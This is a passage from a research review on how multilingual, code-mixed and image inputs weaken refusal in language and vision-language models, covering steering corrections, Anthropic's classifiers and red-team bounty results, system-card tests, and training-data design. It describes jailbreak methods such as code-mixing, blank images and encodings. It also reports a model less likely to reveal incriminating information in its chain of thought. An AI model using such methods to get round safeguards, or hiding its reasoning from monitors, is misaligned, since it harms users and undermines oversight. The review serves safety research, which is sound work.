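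A shared direction doesn't guarantee equal safety, because a request must also activate it strongly enough. Harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English. On a scale from 0 (overlapping clusters) to 1 (tight, well-separated clusters), Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 to 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. When Wang and colleagues shifted the activations of requests the models had failed to refuse towards those of refused requests, the models refused nearly all of them, so a request's position in this space helps cause refusal. The clustering score is a weaker guide, since Yoruba scored higher than those three languages, at 0.32, but the model complied with 83% of harmful Yoruba requests.

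The English refusal direction is less effective in some languages with very little training data. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added it to one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Compliance fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had almost no useful effect, even on requests in those languages.

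*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used probes on three models in 18 languages to find the stage at which refusal fails. In the 13 languages with more training data, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even in some languages where the models often complied. In those languages, the models seem to have represented the harm too weakly to trigger refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in later layers, which suggests that the models also failed to recognize the harm. Each harmless request was a copy of a harmful one with the harmful phrase replaced, so the probes may partly have detected vocabulary rather than harm.

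Ifebi and colleagues also tested code-switching, using English requests with only the harmful phrase in another language. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of the requests mixed with Yoruba and 85% of those mixed with Zulu. When the whole request was in Yoruba or Zulu, the rates were 100% and 97%, so the composition gaps were negative. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixing disrupts the model's identification of the language, but their reported internal measurements cover only full translations, so this explanation is untested.

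### Which words influence the reply

In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution analysis to three small models. Each request mixed English with one of ten other languages, which made up about 60% of the text. One set of 814 requests covered widely recognized harms, and another of about 300 covered culture-specific sensitivities. The table gives average harmful compliance rates as judged by GPT-4o.

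| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The rises are upper limits on the composition gap, because the comparison lacks requests written wholly in the other languages.

To see which words mattered, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that measures how the output responds as the input gradually changes from a neutral baseline to the real request. They ranked the words by importance and calculated

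loss of importance = 1/(rank in English) − 1/(rank in mixed request)

A word that drops from first place to fourth therefore loses 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. When a model answered safely in English but harmfully in the mixed version, harm-related words tended to lose importance. In one English and Hindi example, the score of the word meaning "damage" fell from 0.92 to 0.33. Importance changed little when both replies were safe or both were harmful.

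Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the models no longer recognized the harmful intent. But the pattern is correlational, and the harmful words could instead have lost importance because the models complied. Attribution measures a word's influence on the reply the model wrote, and a refusal probably depends more on the harmful words than a compliant answer does.

Their intervention also complicates the explanation that models fail because they overlook harmful words in another language. If that were the reason, translating only those words should reproduce the failure. Mistral complied with 28% of English questions when the most harmful word was translated into Bengali, and with 18% when the two most harmful words were, compared with 64% for natural mixtures. Translating less harmful words led to average compliance of 64% to 65% across languages, much closer to the 72% for natural mixtures.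 The surrounding context seems to matter more than the harmful words themselves. But the models also had to answer in mixed languages, which Song and colleagues found can raise compliance, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the input.

### How an image changes refusal

In some models, adding an irrelevant image can lead the model to answer a harmful request that it refuses as text alone. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested 1,110 openly harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless image. These are form mixtures, since the text alone makes the harm clear. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of the requests as text alone and 61.5% with the images, a composition gap of about 60 points. With a blank image, the rate was still 56.9%.

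Inside the model, inputs with images occupied a different region from text-only inputs. Liu and colleagues reasoned that safety training had acted on the text region, and that images moved requests out of it. They estimated the shift with a meaningless image and subtracted it:

corrected activation = h(text, image) − α[h(text, meaningless image) − h(text)]

Here h is the activation for a given input and α is the strength of the correction. The table shows unsafe reply rates when the correction is calculated separately for each request.

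| Model | Text alone | Text and image | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 61.5% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 57.1% | 1.5% |

The correction is an intervention, so it shows that the shift contributes to the failures. With α equal to 1 and a blank image, the first two terms cancel and leave h(text). For these requests, the correction works largely by making the model respond as though no image were present. It still let the model use images, since LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on science questions, many of which include pictures, fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%.

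The shift could affect recognition or the decision to refuse. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, found signs of poorer recognition. They compared requests that came with an image to the same requests with a written caption instead. Probes distinguished safe from unsafe requests about 90% of the time with captions and about 65% with images. Probes trained on the captioned requests labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe.

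With blank images, the evidence points more to the decision. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, measured refusals of 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. If H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses, then

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Separation shows how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a higher threshold means fewer refusals overall. Applying these formulas to the published rates for one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B gives:

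| Input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Separation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| With a blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests equally well in both conditions, but its threshold for refusing was higher with the blank image. This threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 model settings tested, rising in seven and falling in ten, so an image doesn't always make a model less safe. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, went from refusing 40.0% of harmless requests to 74.1%. In eight settings, models also became worse at distinguishing the two kinds of request, which suggests that images sometimes weaken recognition too.

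In most of the models, the image came after the request. Because these models work through input in order, a later image can't change how they process the request, yet refusals still changed. In one model, Zhang and colleagues added the image's effect on the activations to text-only requests, and the refusal rate rose by 21 percentage points. When they removed that effect from requests with images, the rate fell by 17 points. A random change of the same size had neither effect.

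These results conflict with the conclusion of *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that refusal depends primarily on the text. But half of the paper's ten models refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests in every image condition, so a change would have been hard to detect. The paper's evidence about harmful pictures is stronger. Given a neutral request for the steps of the activity shown, the models refused 10% to 93% of natural harmful images and 62% to 100% of images containing harmful writing.

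Li and colleagues also found an average of 88 neurons per model, fewer than one in 10,000, that strongly affected refusal of harmful text. Suppressing them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points. Using the same method, they found zero to nine neurons per model that respond to harmful images, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. Models may therefore lack a similarly compact mechanism for refusing harmful images.

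### When the image supplies the harm

Restoring the model's response to the text can't be enough when the text is harmless. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests that become dangerous only when combined with an image. In their pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harm and 53.3% of the time when the image supplied it. The 53.3% matches the model's score on SIUO, the benchmark of joint-meaning mixtures described earlier. The 45-point difference is a composition gap only if the text version covered the same requests.

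Xiao and colleagues read 200 of the model's failed replies. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous detail in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the detail but missed its implication, as when it identified a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts. Judging by the replies, the first is a failure of perception and the second a failure of inference. Neither group shows the model identifying a request as harmful and helping anyway. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) similarly found that models could interpret the image and the text separately but failed to combine them.

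Attention, which determines how much the model draws on each part of the input, showed a similar contrast. In the layers most closely linked to refusal, harm-related words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harm-related image regions received 3.0% of the attention to the image. The percentages are hard to compare directly, because a dangerous object may occupy a small part of an image while a harmful word makes up a large part of a short request. Attention is also only correlational evidence, and the researchers compared text requests that the models refused with image requests that they failed to refuse, which would tend to exaggerate the contrast.

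Xiao and colleagues computed their correction by taking the model's mean activation on harmful text that it refused and subtracting its mean activation on image-text requests that it wrongly answered. They added this difference at various layers and measured how much it raised the model's tendency to refuse risky requests and ordinary questions about images. In the layers that drive refusal, it raised the tendency to refuse both. Slightly earlier, at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma 3 12B, it affected risky requests much more than ordinary questions.

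They then adjusted the added vector to preserve its effect on risky requests and reduce its effect on ordinary ones, without changing the model's parameters. They used 300 examples from VLSBench and 217 ordinary questions from MM-Vet to do this. The next table compares the resulting unsafe response rates with those of an earlier correction by Zou and colleagues, which removes the part of an image's shift that makes a request look safer. In the SIUO and first HoliSafe columns, neither the image nor the text is harmful alone, while in the last column the image is harmful.

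| Model | Correction | SIUO | HoliSafe, combination only | VLSBench | HoliSafe, unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 46.7% | 56.7% | 34.1% | 92.5% |
| | Zou and colleagues | 42.5% | 86.5% | 35.1% | 80.6% |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 19.8% | 19.4% | 1.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 68.9% | 82.2% | 69.4% | 96.7% |
| | Zou and colleagues | 57.5% | 80.5% | 65.1% | 94.9% |
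| | Xiao and colleagues | 23.4% | 21.6% | 3.0% | 64.6% |

The earlier correction helped little and made Qwen much less safe on HoliSafe's joint-meaning mixtures. Removing an image's distortion is of limited use if the model hasn't detected the danger. The newer correction transferred well to SIUO, which was not used to fit it. The newer correction's VLSBench results are less informative because the examples used to fit it came from that benchmark.

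### Why a correction may refuse harmless inputs

A correction that only makes refusal more likely lowers the threshold for refusing without better separating harmful requests from harmless ones. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with a blank image, where the separation is 1.12, a threshold low enough to refuse 95% of the harmful requests would also refuse about 70% of the harmless ones, which were chosen because they sounded risky. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal in practice. It identified distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them led to the same trade-off.

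When Liu and colleagues set α above 1, unsafe replies sometimes became rarer still, but the model grew too cautious to be useful. Xiao and colleagues' vector had a similar effect on Gemma before they adjusted it. It cut unsafe responses on SIUO to 11.4%, but the model's score on MM-Vet fell from 62.8 to 56.0. After the adjustment, the unsafe rate was 23.4% and the MM-Vet score was 62.3, so the model recovered most of its ability but lost some safety. The adjustment used MM-Vet questions as its harmless examples, so MM-Vet isn't an independent check. On MME, a separate test, Gemma showed the same pattern, scoring 2,111 without the vector, 2,002 with the original vector and 2,084 with the adjusted one.

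More refusals don't explain all of Xiao and colleagues' improvement. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. That 32-point rise exceeds the 27-point rise in safe responses, so many of the new safe responses must have been helpful. However, harmless requests with alarming images would test over-refusal better than SIUO, which contains only dangerous combinations, or the general ability tests, which consist of ordinary questions.

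These corrections leave the model's parameters unchanged, so their success implies that the model already had part of the required ability. For the form mixtures that Liu and colleagues tested, it had nearly all of it, since the corrected models refused about as reliably as they did on text. Joint-meaning mixtures also require knowing which combinations are dangerous, and a single vector is unlikely to contain that knowledge. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a model that already refuses reliably when the text states the harm. Even then, Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe responses to about a fifth of the pairs in SIUO and nearly two thirds of the HoliSafe pairs with unsafe images.

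## What AI developers report from their own training and testing

Only the companies that build the leading models know what the safety training included, so only they can deliberately leave out a kind of input and then test how the model handles it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results of this sort, mostly about new kinds of input rather than new combinations of familiar ones.

### Teaching a model written safety rules

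In most safety training, a model sees examples of good replies and has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI developed it for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. The training has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
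2. A reasoning model receives requests along with the safety rules that apply to them. For each request it writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then a reply. A scoring model that can also see the rules filters out poor examples.
3. Developers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model from the first step on the remaining requests, chains of thought and replies. Because the prompts no longer contain the rules, the model has to learn to recall them.
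4. In reinforcement learning, the scoring model grades further replies against the rules.

The method might suit mixed inputs because a rule about content applies whatever form the request takes. OpenAI gives an example of a mixed input in which an encoded request was placed inside instructions in ordinary English. Its o1 model decoded the request in its chain of thought, identified it as a request for help breaking the law, and refused. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 would answer harmful requests written in a different encoding. But the o1 result is a single example chosen by OpenAI, and it doesn't show whether o1's safety training included encoded requests.

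OpenAI tested this more directly with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of the training to see its effect. OpenAI left some kinds of input, such as non-English or encoded requests, out of the safety data, then tested the model on them. The announcement reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios" but gives no figures.

This test covers only new single input types, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that safety training carries over to combinations. To test that, developers would have to include, say, French requests and encoded requests separately in the safety data and leave out only encoded French requests.

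It's also hard to tell how much the written rules contribute. OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. However, o1 differed from GPT-4o in both its reasoning training and its safety training, and either could have helped.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a later OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, studies whether training a model to behave well in some realistic situations improves its behaviour in other domains. This is transfer between subject areas, so the paper neither confirms nor limits the claim about languages and encodings.

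Newer models may also make the method harder to study. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A reader could follow o1's chain of thought from the encoded text to the rule and the refusal. Astra's chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision.

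### Classifiers trained on altered requests

Developers can also leave the model as it is and add classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained such classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model write harmless and harmful requests and replies for each kind.

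Sharma and colleagues then altered these training examples while keeping their meaning. They translated them into other languages, had a language model reword them, varied the developer's standing instructions, applied known jailbreak techniques, and sometimes combined several of these changes in one example. They withheld some details to protect the system. They also added examples from an automated attacker, a language model that received descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones.

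The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it. After each piece of text, it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. In training, its estimate after t pieces is

p = (1 − ω)s_t + ω max(s₁, …, s_t)

where s_t is the latest raw score, between 0 and 1, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. By the end, the estimate is the highest score so far, so raw scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 give estimates of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how Anthropic uses the classifier, which cuts off the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold.

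Screening outputs could be especially useful for mixed inputs, because a request in an unusual form may still get its answer in ordinary prose, where the harm is easier to recognize. An attacker could also ask for a disguised answer, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a coded exchange or make the reply unintelligible on its own. In their tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the output classifiers did better than the input classifiers.

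### Attacks in unfamiliar forms

For that test, Sharma and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. They built jailbreak attempts around ten questions, combining known attack techniques with changes such as translation, ciphers and rewording. They kept only attempts that drew harmful answers from a model without safety training. This excluded inputs too garbled to understand, which many of the tests described earlier would have counted as safe.

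Of these attempts, 5,681 used techniques and text changes that did not appear in the altered training examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them with only its own safety training. With the classifiers added, the system blocked more than 95%, and no single text change got answers to all ten questions.

This is good evidence that a classifier can recognize harm in forms it wasn't trained on, at least within a narrow subject, since all the attempts concerned the same ten questions. Sharma and colleagues also set the blocking thresholds using their collection of jailbreak attempts, which would inflate the result if the collection included the unfamiliar ones. Because the training data already contained combinations, the result doesn't show that classifiers trained only on separate changes would work on combined ones. The published rate combines all the attempts, so it can't be used to calculate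 a composition gap either.

Classifiers trained with more kinds of text change generally caught more harmful content at the same rate of false alarms. The experiment used a quarter of the full amount of training text, so the improvement came from variety, not volume. Uselis and colleagues also found that variety helped with combinations of image properties. However, Sharma and colleagues did not separately test how the number of examples combining several changes affected the results, which a developer worried about mixed inputs would most want to know.

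About 183 active participants also attacked an earlier prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. They tried many approaches, including encodings and writing inside images, and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. No participant got more than six fully detailed answers, even across several reports.

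The most successful reports used harmless-sounding wording for a question or drew out very long answers that scored well because of their length. Attackers could choose their own methods, yet unusual formats were not among the main successful strategies. This suggests that the weak points were disguised meaning and the scoring method, which fits the earlier evidence that mixtures of form are the easier problem. However, attackers may have dropped some formats because they found the other methods first.

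Sharma and colleagues tested a random tenth of the attackers' prompts on several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. The attackers had also designed their prompts to beat the classifiers, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much the classifiers help.

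### Harmless requests that the classifiers block

The prototype that withstood these attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which would have made it unusable. For the later chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used more kinds of altered examples. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

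An average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate of wrongful refusals on rare inputs, just as it can hide a higher rate of harmful compliance. If 2% of the conversations mixed languages and all the extra refusals fell on that group, the classifiers would have wrongly blocked 19% of mixed-language conversations while the overall figure stayed at 0.38 percentage points. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, but it is worth checking because the training teaches a classifier to distrust translated or disguised text.

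Anthropic's next system also uses probes on the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes how they were developed alongside new classifiers. Outside groups, including the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes, attacked versions of the system. OpenAI also added activation-based classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect misuse in cybersecurity. These safeguards can catch requests that a model recognizes as harmful but doesn't refuse. They would probably help less when the model doesn't recognize the harm, as seems to happen in Yoruba and Zulu.

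### Inputs tested in recent system cards

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, show which kinds of input the developers test. The table compares tests from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with those from Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Neither model is still the newest. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) about eleven weeks after the Astra card.

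| Model | Test | Input | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Difficult requests | Conversations based on real use | At least as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| | Image input | Text and images together | Generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| | Agent tasks | Requests to a model with tools | Safer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| | Jailbreaks | Attacks written by other models | High refusal rates |
| | Indirect prompt injection | Malicious instructions in outside content | 99.79% resisted, up from 96.23% |
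| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text to text | Text | 0.10-point change from Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| | Multilingual | Several languages | 0.11-point change |
| | Image to text | Images | 0.33-point change |

OpenAI describes tests of at least three kinds of combination: text with images, requests with tools, and a user's task with instructions from another source. None of the descriptions from OpenAI or Google mentions a sentence in two languages, or an image with a question in a language other than English. The Astra card's chapters on model safety and robustness have no section on languages. OpenAI and Google may have run such tests without describing them, or included mixed-language requests in a broader set of tests.

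Google reports only how much each score changed between versions. A model's scores on separate tests can change little even if its results on mixed inputs are much worse, as Gemini 3 Pro's were in *Omni-SafetyBench*.

OpenAI's image test uses disallowed requests and measures how often the model replies safely. The company ran it without the public service's filters, so the results reflect the model's own training. The model scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol only on hateful content, and that difference was not statistically significant. But OpenAI's system card doesn't include how many of the requests are recognizably harmful from the text alone, a problem Hu and colleagues found in earlier image tests. It also doesn't compare these requests with text-only versions, so any difference in safety between the two is unknown.

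In the agent tests, OpenAI judged the model's actions as well as its final reply. This matters because Cartagena and Teixeira found that a model can make a forbidden tool call and then refuse in words. Other tests used conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. Astra improved on all of these tests. Like joint-meaning mixtures, they require the model to combine clues, but the clues come from successive messages rather than different kinds of input.

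Prompt injection failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI produced these attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also trained Astra against attacks of this kind, so the model could be less resistant to attacks from other sources.

The jailbreak tests provide a better check on generalization. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra's refusal rates were high. Astra also did better than earlier models in longer conversations, where unfamiliar attackers could adapt to its answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful in these conversations only if it withstands every attempt, which is a demanding standard. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt would withstand 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

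OpenAI describes the attackers in the longer conversations as quite different from those used in training, but it doesn't list which languages or formats they used. Because unfamiliar attackers may still use familiar kinds of input, the tests show that resistance carried over to new attackers, but not whether it carried over to new combinations of inputs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections for images and jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that relied on an image could belong in either.

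Comparisons with older models can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI had instructed the attackers who wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do worse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI built those tests the same way, part of the difference comes from the choice of prompts.

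Newer models don't always refuse plain harmful requests more reliably. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models, though it rarely refused harmless ones. Its responses improved with safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude.ai adds to each conversation. A composition gap measured without this prompt could therefore differ from the one Claude.ai users encounter.

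## What to put in the training data

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of safety training with and without mixed inputs. Developers who must choose data now can use results from related problems, but each choice will rest partly on inference.

| Design choice | What researchers tested it on | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Include every pair of settings | Finding faults in software | That covering pairs is enough to train a model |
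| Train on combined tasks | Operations on data, and tool calls | That refusal behaves like these tasks |
| Reward the same reply to a plain request and its altered version | Jailbreaks written as text | That it works across languages, formats and modalities |
| Train on trick questions | Disguised harmful requests | That it helps with unfamiliar forms |
| Order examples from easy to hard | Subjects with few training examples | That rare forms behave like rare subjects |
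| Add harmless versions of harmful requests | Requests in many languages | That it stops models refusing mixtures as such |

### Covering every pair of settings

Suppose a developer wants safe behaviour in five languages, four formats (prose, code, tables and web markup), four modality settings (typed text alone, with an image, with speech, or with both) and three nesting depths (zero, one or two levels). That makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 combinations. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each, the full set would contain 48,000 examples.

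Software testers face the same problem when a program has many options. They usually solve it with a pairwise covering array, a list of combinations in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. The developer's four factors give 95 pairs, such as Korean with tables or tables with speech. Each combination contains six of these pairs, so a short list can include them all.

The list needs at least 20 combinations, because each of the 5 × 4 pairs of language and format needs its own. Colbourn gives a general lower bound, which is the product of the two largest numbers of settings. Here 20 is also enough. Each cell in the table below is one combination, showing the modality setting and then the nesting depth. "Image" means typed text with an image, and "speech" means typed text with speech.

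| | Prose | Code | Table | Web markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Text, 0 | Image, 1 | Speech, 2 | Both, 0 |
| Spanish | Image, 2 | Text, 2 | Both, 0 | Speech, 1 |
| Hindi | Speech, 1 | Both, 2 | Text, 1 | Image, 0 |
| Korean | Both, 1 | Speech, 0 | Image, 2 | Text, 2 |
| Swahili | Speech, 0 | Both, 1 | Text, 2 | Image, 1 |

The first four rows come from two Latin squares, grids in which each symbol occurs once in every row and column. One square sets the modality and the other sets the depth, and together they pair every modality with every depth. The fifth language then needs only four more combinations.

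A simpler method gives 25 combinations. The languages get numbers a = 0 to 4 and the formats get numbers b = 0 to 4, with a placeholder for the missing fifth format. The modality number is the remainder when a + b is divided by 5, and the depth number is the remainder when a + 2b is divided by 5. Because 5 is prime, every pair of numbers appears for any two of the four factors. Any real setting can then replace a placeholder.

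Pairwise arrays can miss failures that occur only when three settings are combined. The table includes Korean with tables, tables with speech, and Korean with speech, but never a Korean table with speech. There are 248 possible triples of settings, and each combination contains four, so 20 combinations include at most 80 triples, or about a third. Covering every triple takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations.

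This limit matters moderately in software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of the failures in a web server, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer caused almost 90% in total. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker recommend testing combinations of more than two values to catch faults that are harder to find. Nobody has measured the corresponding shares for refusals.

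The arrays are less powerful for testing language models than for ordinary software. A software fault usually appears every time the settings that cause it are combined, but a model may refuse one request and fulfil the next, so each combination needs many requests. A bad result in one cell could also come from any of six pairs of settings, so testers have to change one setting at a time to find the cause.

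An array that is enough for testing may not be enough for training, because a test only has to reveal a problem, whereas training has to teach a rule that extends to other combinations. In the table, Korean tables always come with an image and two levels of nesting, so a model might learn to refuse only that combination. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem likewise required each part to occur in varied settings. The 20 combinations include every pair but make up only 8% of all possible combinations, and Uselis and colleagues' image networks performed at chance when training covered less than a tenth of the possible combinations. A developer could reduce the risk by using several different arrays, which together include more triples.

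The example also has no sentences that mix its five languages. Adding each of the ten language pairs as a setting would raise the total to 720 combinations and the pairwise minimum to 60.

Developers can build on the safety data they already have. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe ways to measure how many combinations an existing set of tests includes, and the same count would show which pairs a safety dataset lacks. The dataset also needs examples of each input type on its own. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that safety learned in languages with plenty of data doesn't reliably carry over to other languages without some training examples in them.

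### Training on combined tasks

Developers can train a model on combinations, or train it on the separate parts and rely on it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on data structures, which are ways of organizing data, such as lists and trees. One copy of the model Qwen3-4B practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another practised tasks that combined several operations. Both copies trained for the same number of steps and earned a reward only when the final answer was correct.

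Training on single operations often improved those operations but did little for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved both. The difference grew when a task alternated insertions with deletions, and it was largest when the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. On the branching tasks, the model trained on single operations performed each one almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the full task quickly fell to near zero as the problems got longer.

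A combined task includes more operations, so the copy trained on combined tasks got more practice per training step. But extra practice can't explain the branching result, because both copies were already close to perfect on the single operations. Two other models showed the same pattern on alternating operations, as did a small experiment with tool calls.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. If ε is the error rate on single operations, then under certain assumptions

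chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε

where C measures how well the single-operation training covers the situations that arise during a combined task. C is at least the number of steps. With an error rate of 1%, ten steps and perfectly matched situations, the bound is 10%. If training contains one of those situations at only a fifth of the matching rate, C rises to 50 and the bound to 50%. If a situation never occurs in training, the bound disappears. Transfer in the other direction is easier. When a mistake at the first step always spoils the result, the error rate on first steps can't exceed the failure rate on whole tasks.

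Refusing a mixed request takes only a few steps, so accumulated errors should matter less than situations missing from the training data. Pure inputs include no examples of judging a meaning assembled from two sources. That step resembles merging branches, which suggests that combined examples matter most for joint-meaning mixtures. This is an inference, since none of He and colleagues' tasks involved safety. Training on combined examples also brought only modest gains when a new task required an unfamiliar skill, so it probably can't make up for a language the model handles poorly.

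The training method also mattered. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well on problems of the size they were trained on but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning worked better. If safety training behaves the same way, fine-tuning a model on fixed refusals of mixed requests would work less well than using those requests in reinforcement learning.

Little published work seems to include safety training on code-switched or multi-format requests. Gupta and colleagues review post-training methods for mixed languages, but these mostly teach models to translate, retrieve documents, follow instructions or write more natural mixed text. The closest examples come from Anthropic, which trained classifiers on data that included some examples combining several changes, and from Pan and colleagues, who converted existing safety data into new modalities, which helped only slightly.

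Good mixed examples are hard to produce. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) used four automatic methods to mix Romanian sentences with four other languages. When people checked a sample of 715, they kept only 391. Gupta and colleagues report that training on a smaller, filtered set of synthetic sentences can produce a better model than training on the full set.

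Gupta and colleagues also recommend keeping instructions in a widely used language such as English and mixing languages only in the content. That advice may work better for ordinary tasks than for refusals. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, translating the less harmful words around a request weakened refusal more than translating the harmful ones. A safety dataset that always kept the surrounding instruction in English could therefore leave out the harder cases.

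### Rewarding the same reply in every form

For form mixtures, developers can use the model's own behaviour on plain requests as the target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this at Google DeepMind with jailbreaks that add text around a request without changing what it asks for. The model first replies to the plain request. Training then makes the same reply more probable when the request appears in its altered form, by minimizing

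loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | altered request, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th piece of the reply to the plain request. The loss is small when the altered request leads to the plain request's reply. A second version works on activations. It minimizes the average of

‖h(altered request) − h₀(plain request)‖²

where h is an activation in the model during training and h₀ is the matching activation in a frozen copy. It compares only the final stretch of text that the two requests share.

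The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first two tests contain harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and the last two contain harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training | Complied, ClearHarm | Complied, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Same reply | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Same activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
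| Preference optimization | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

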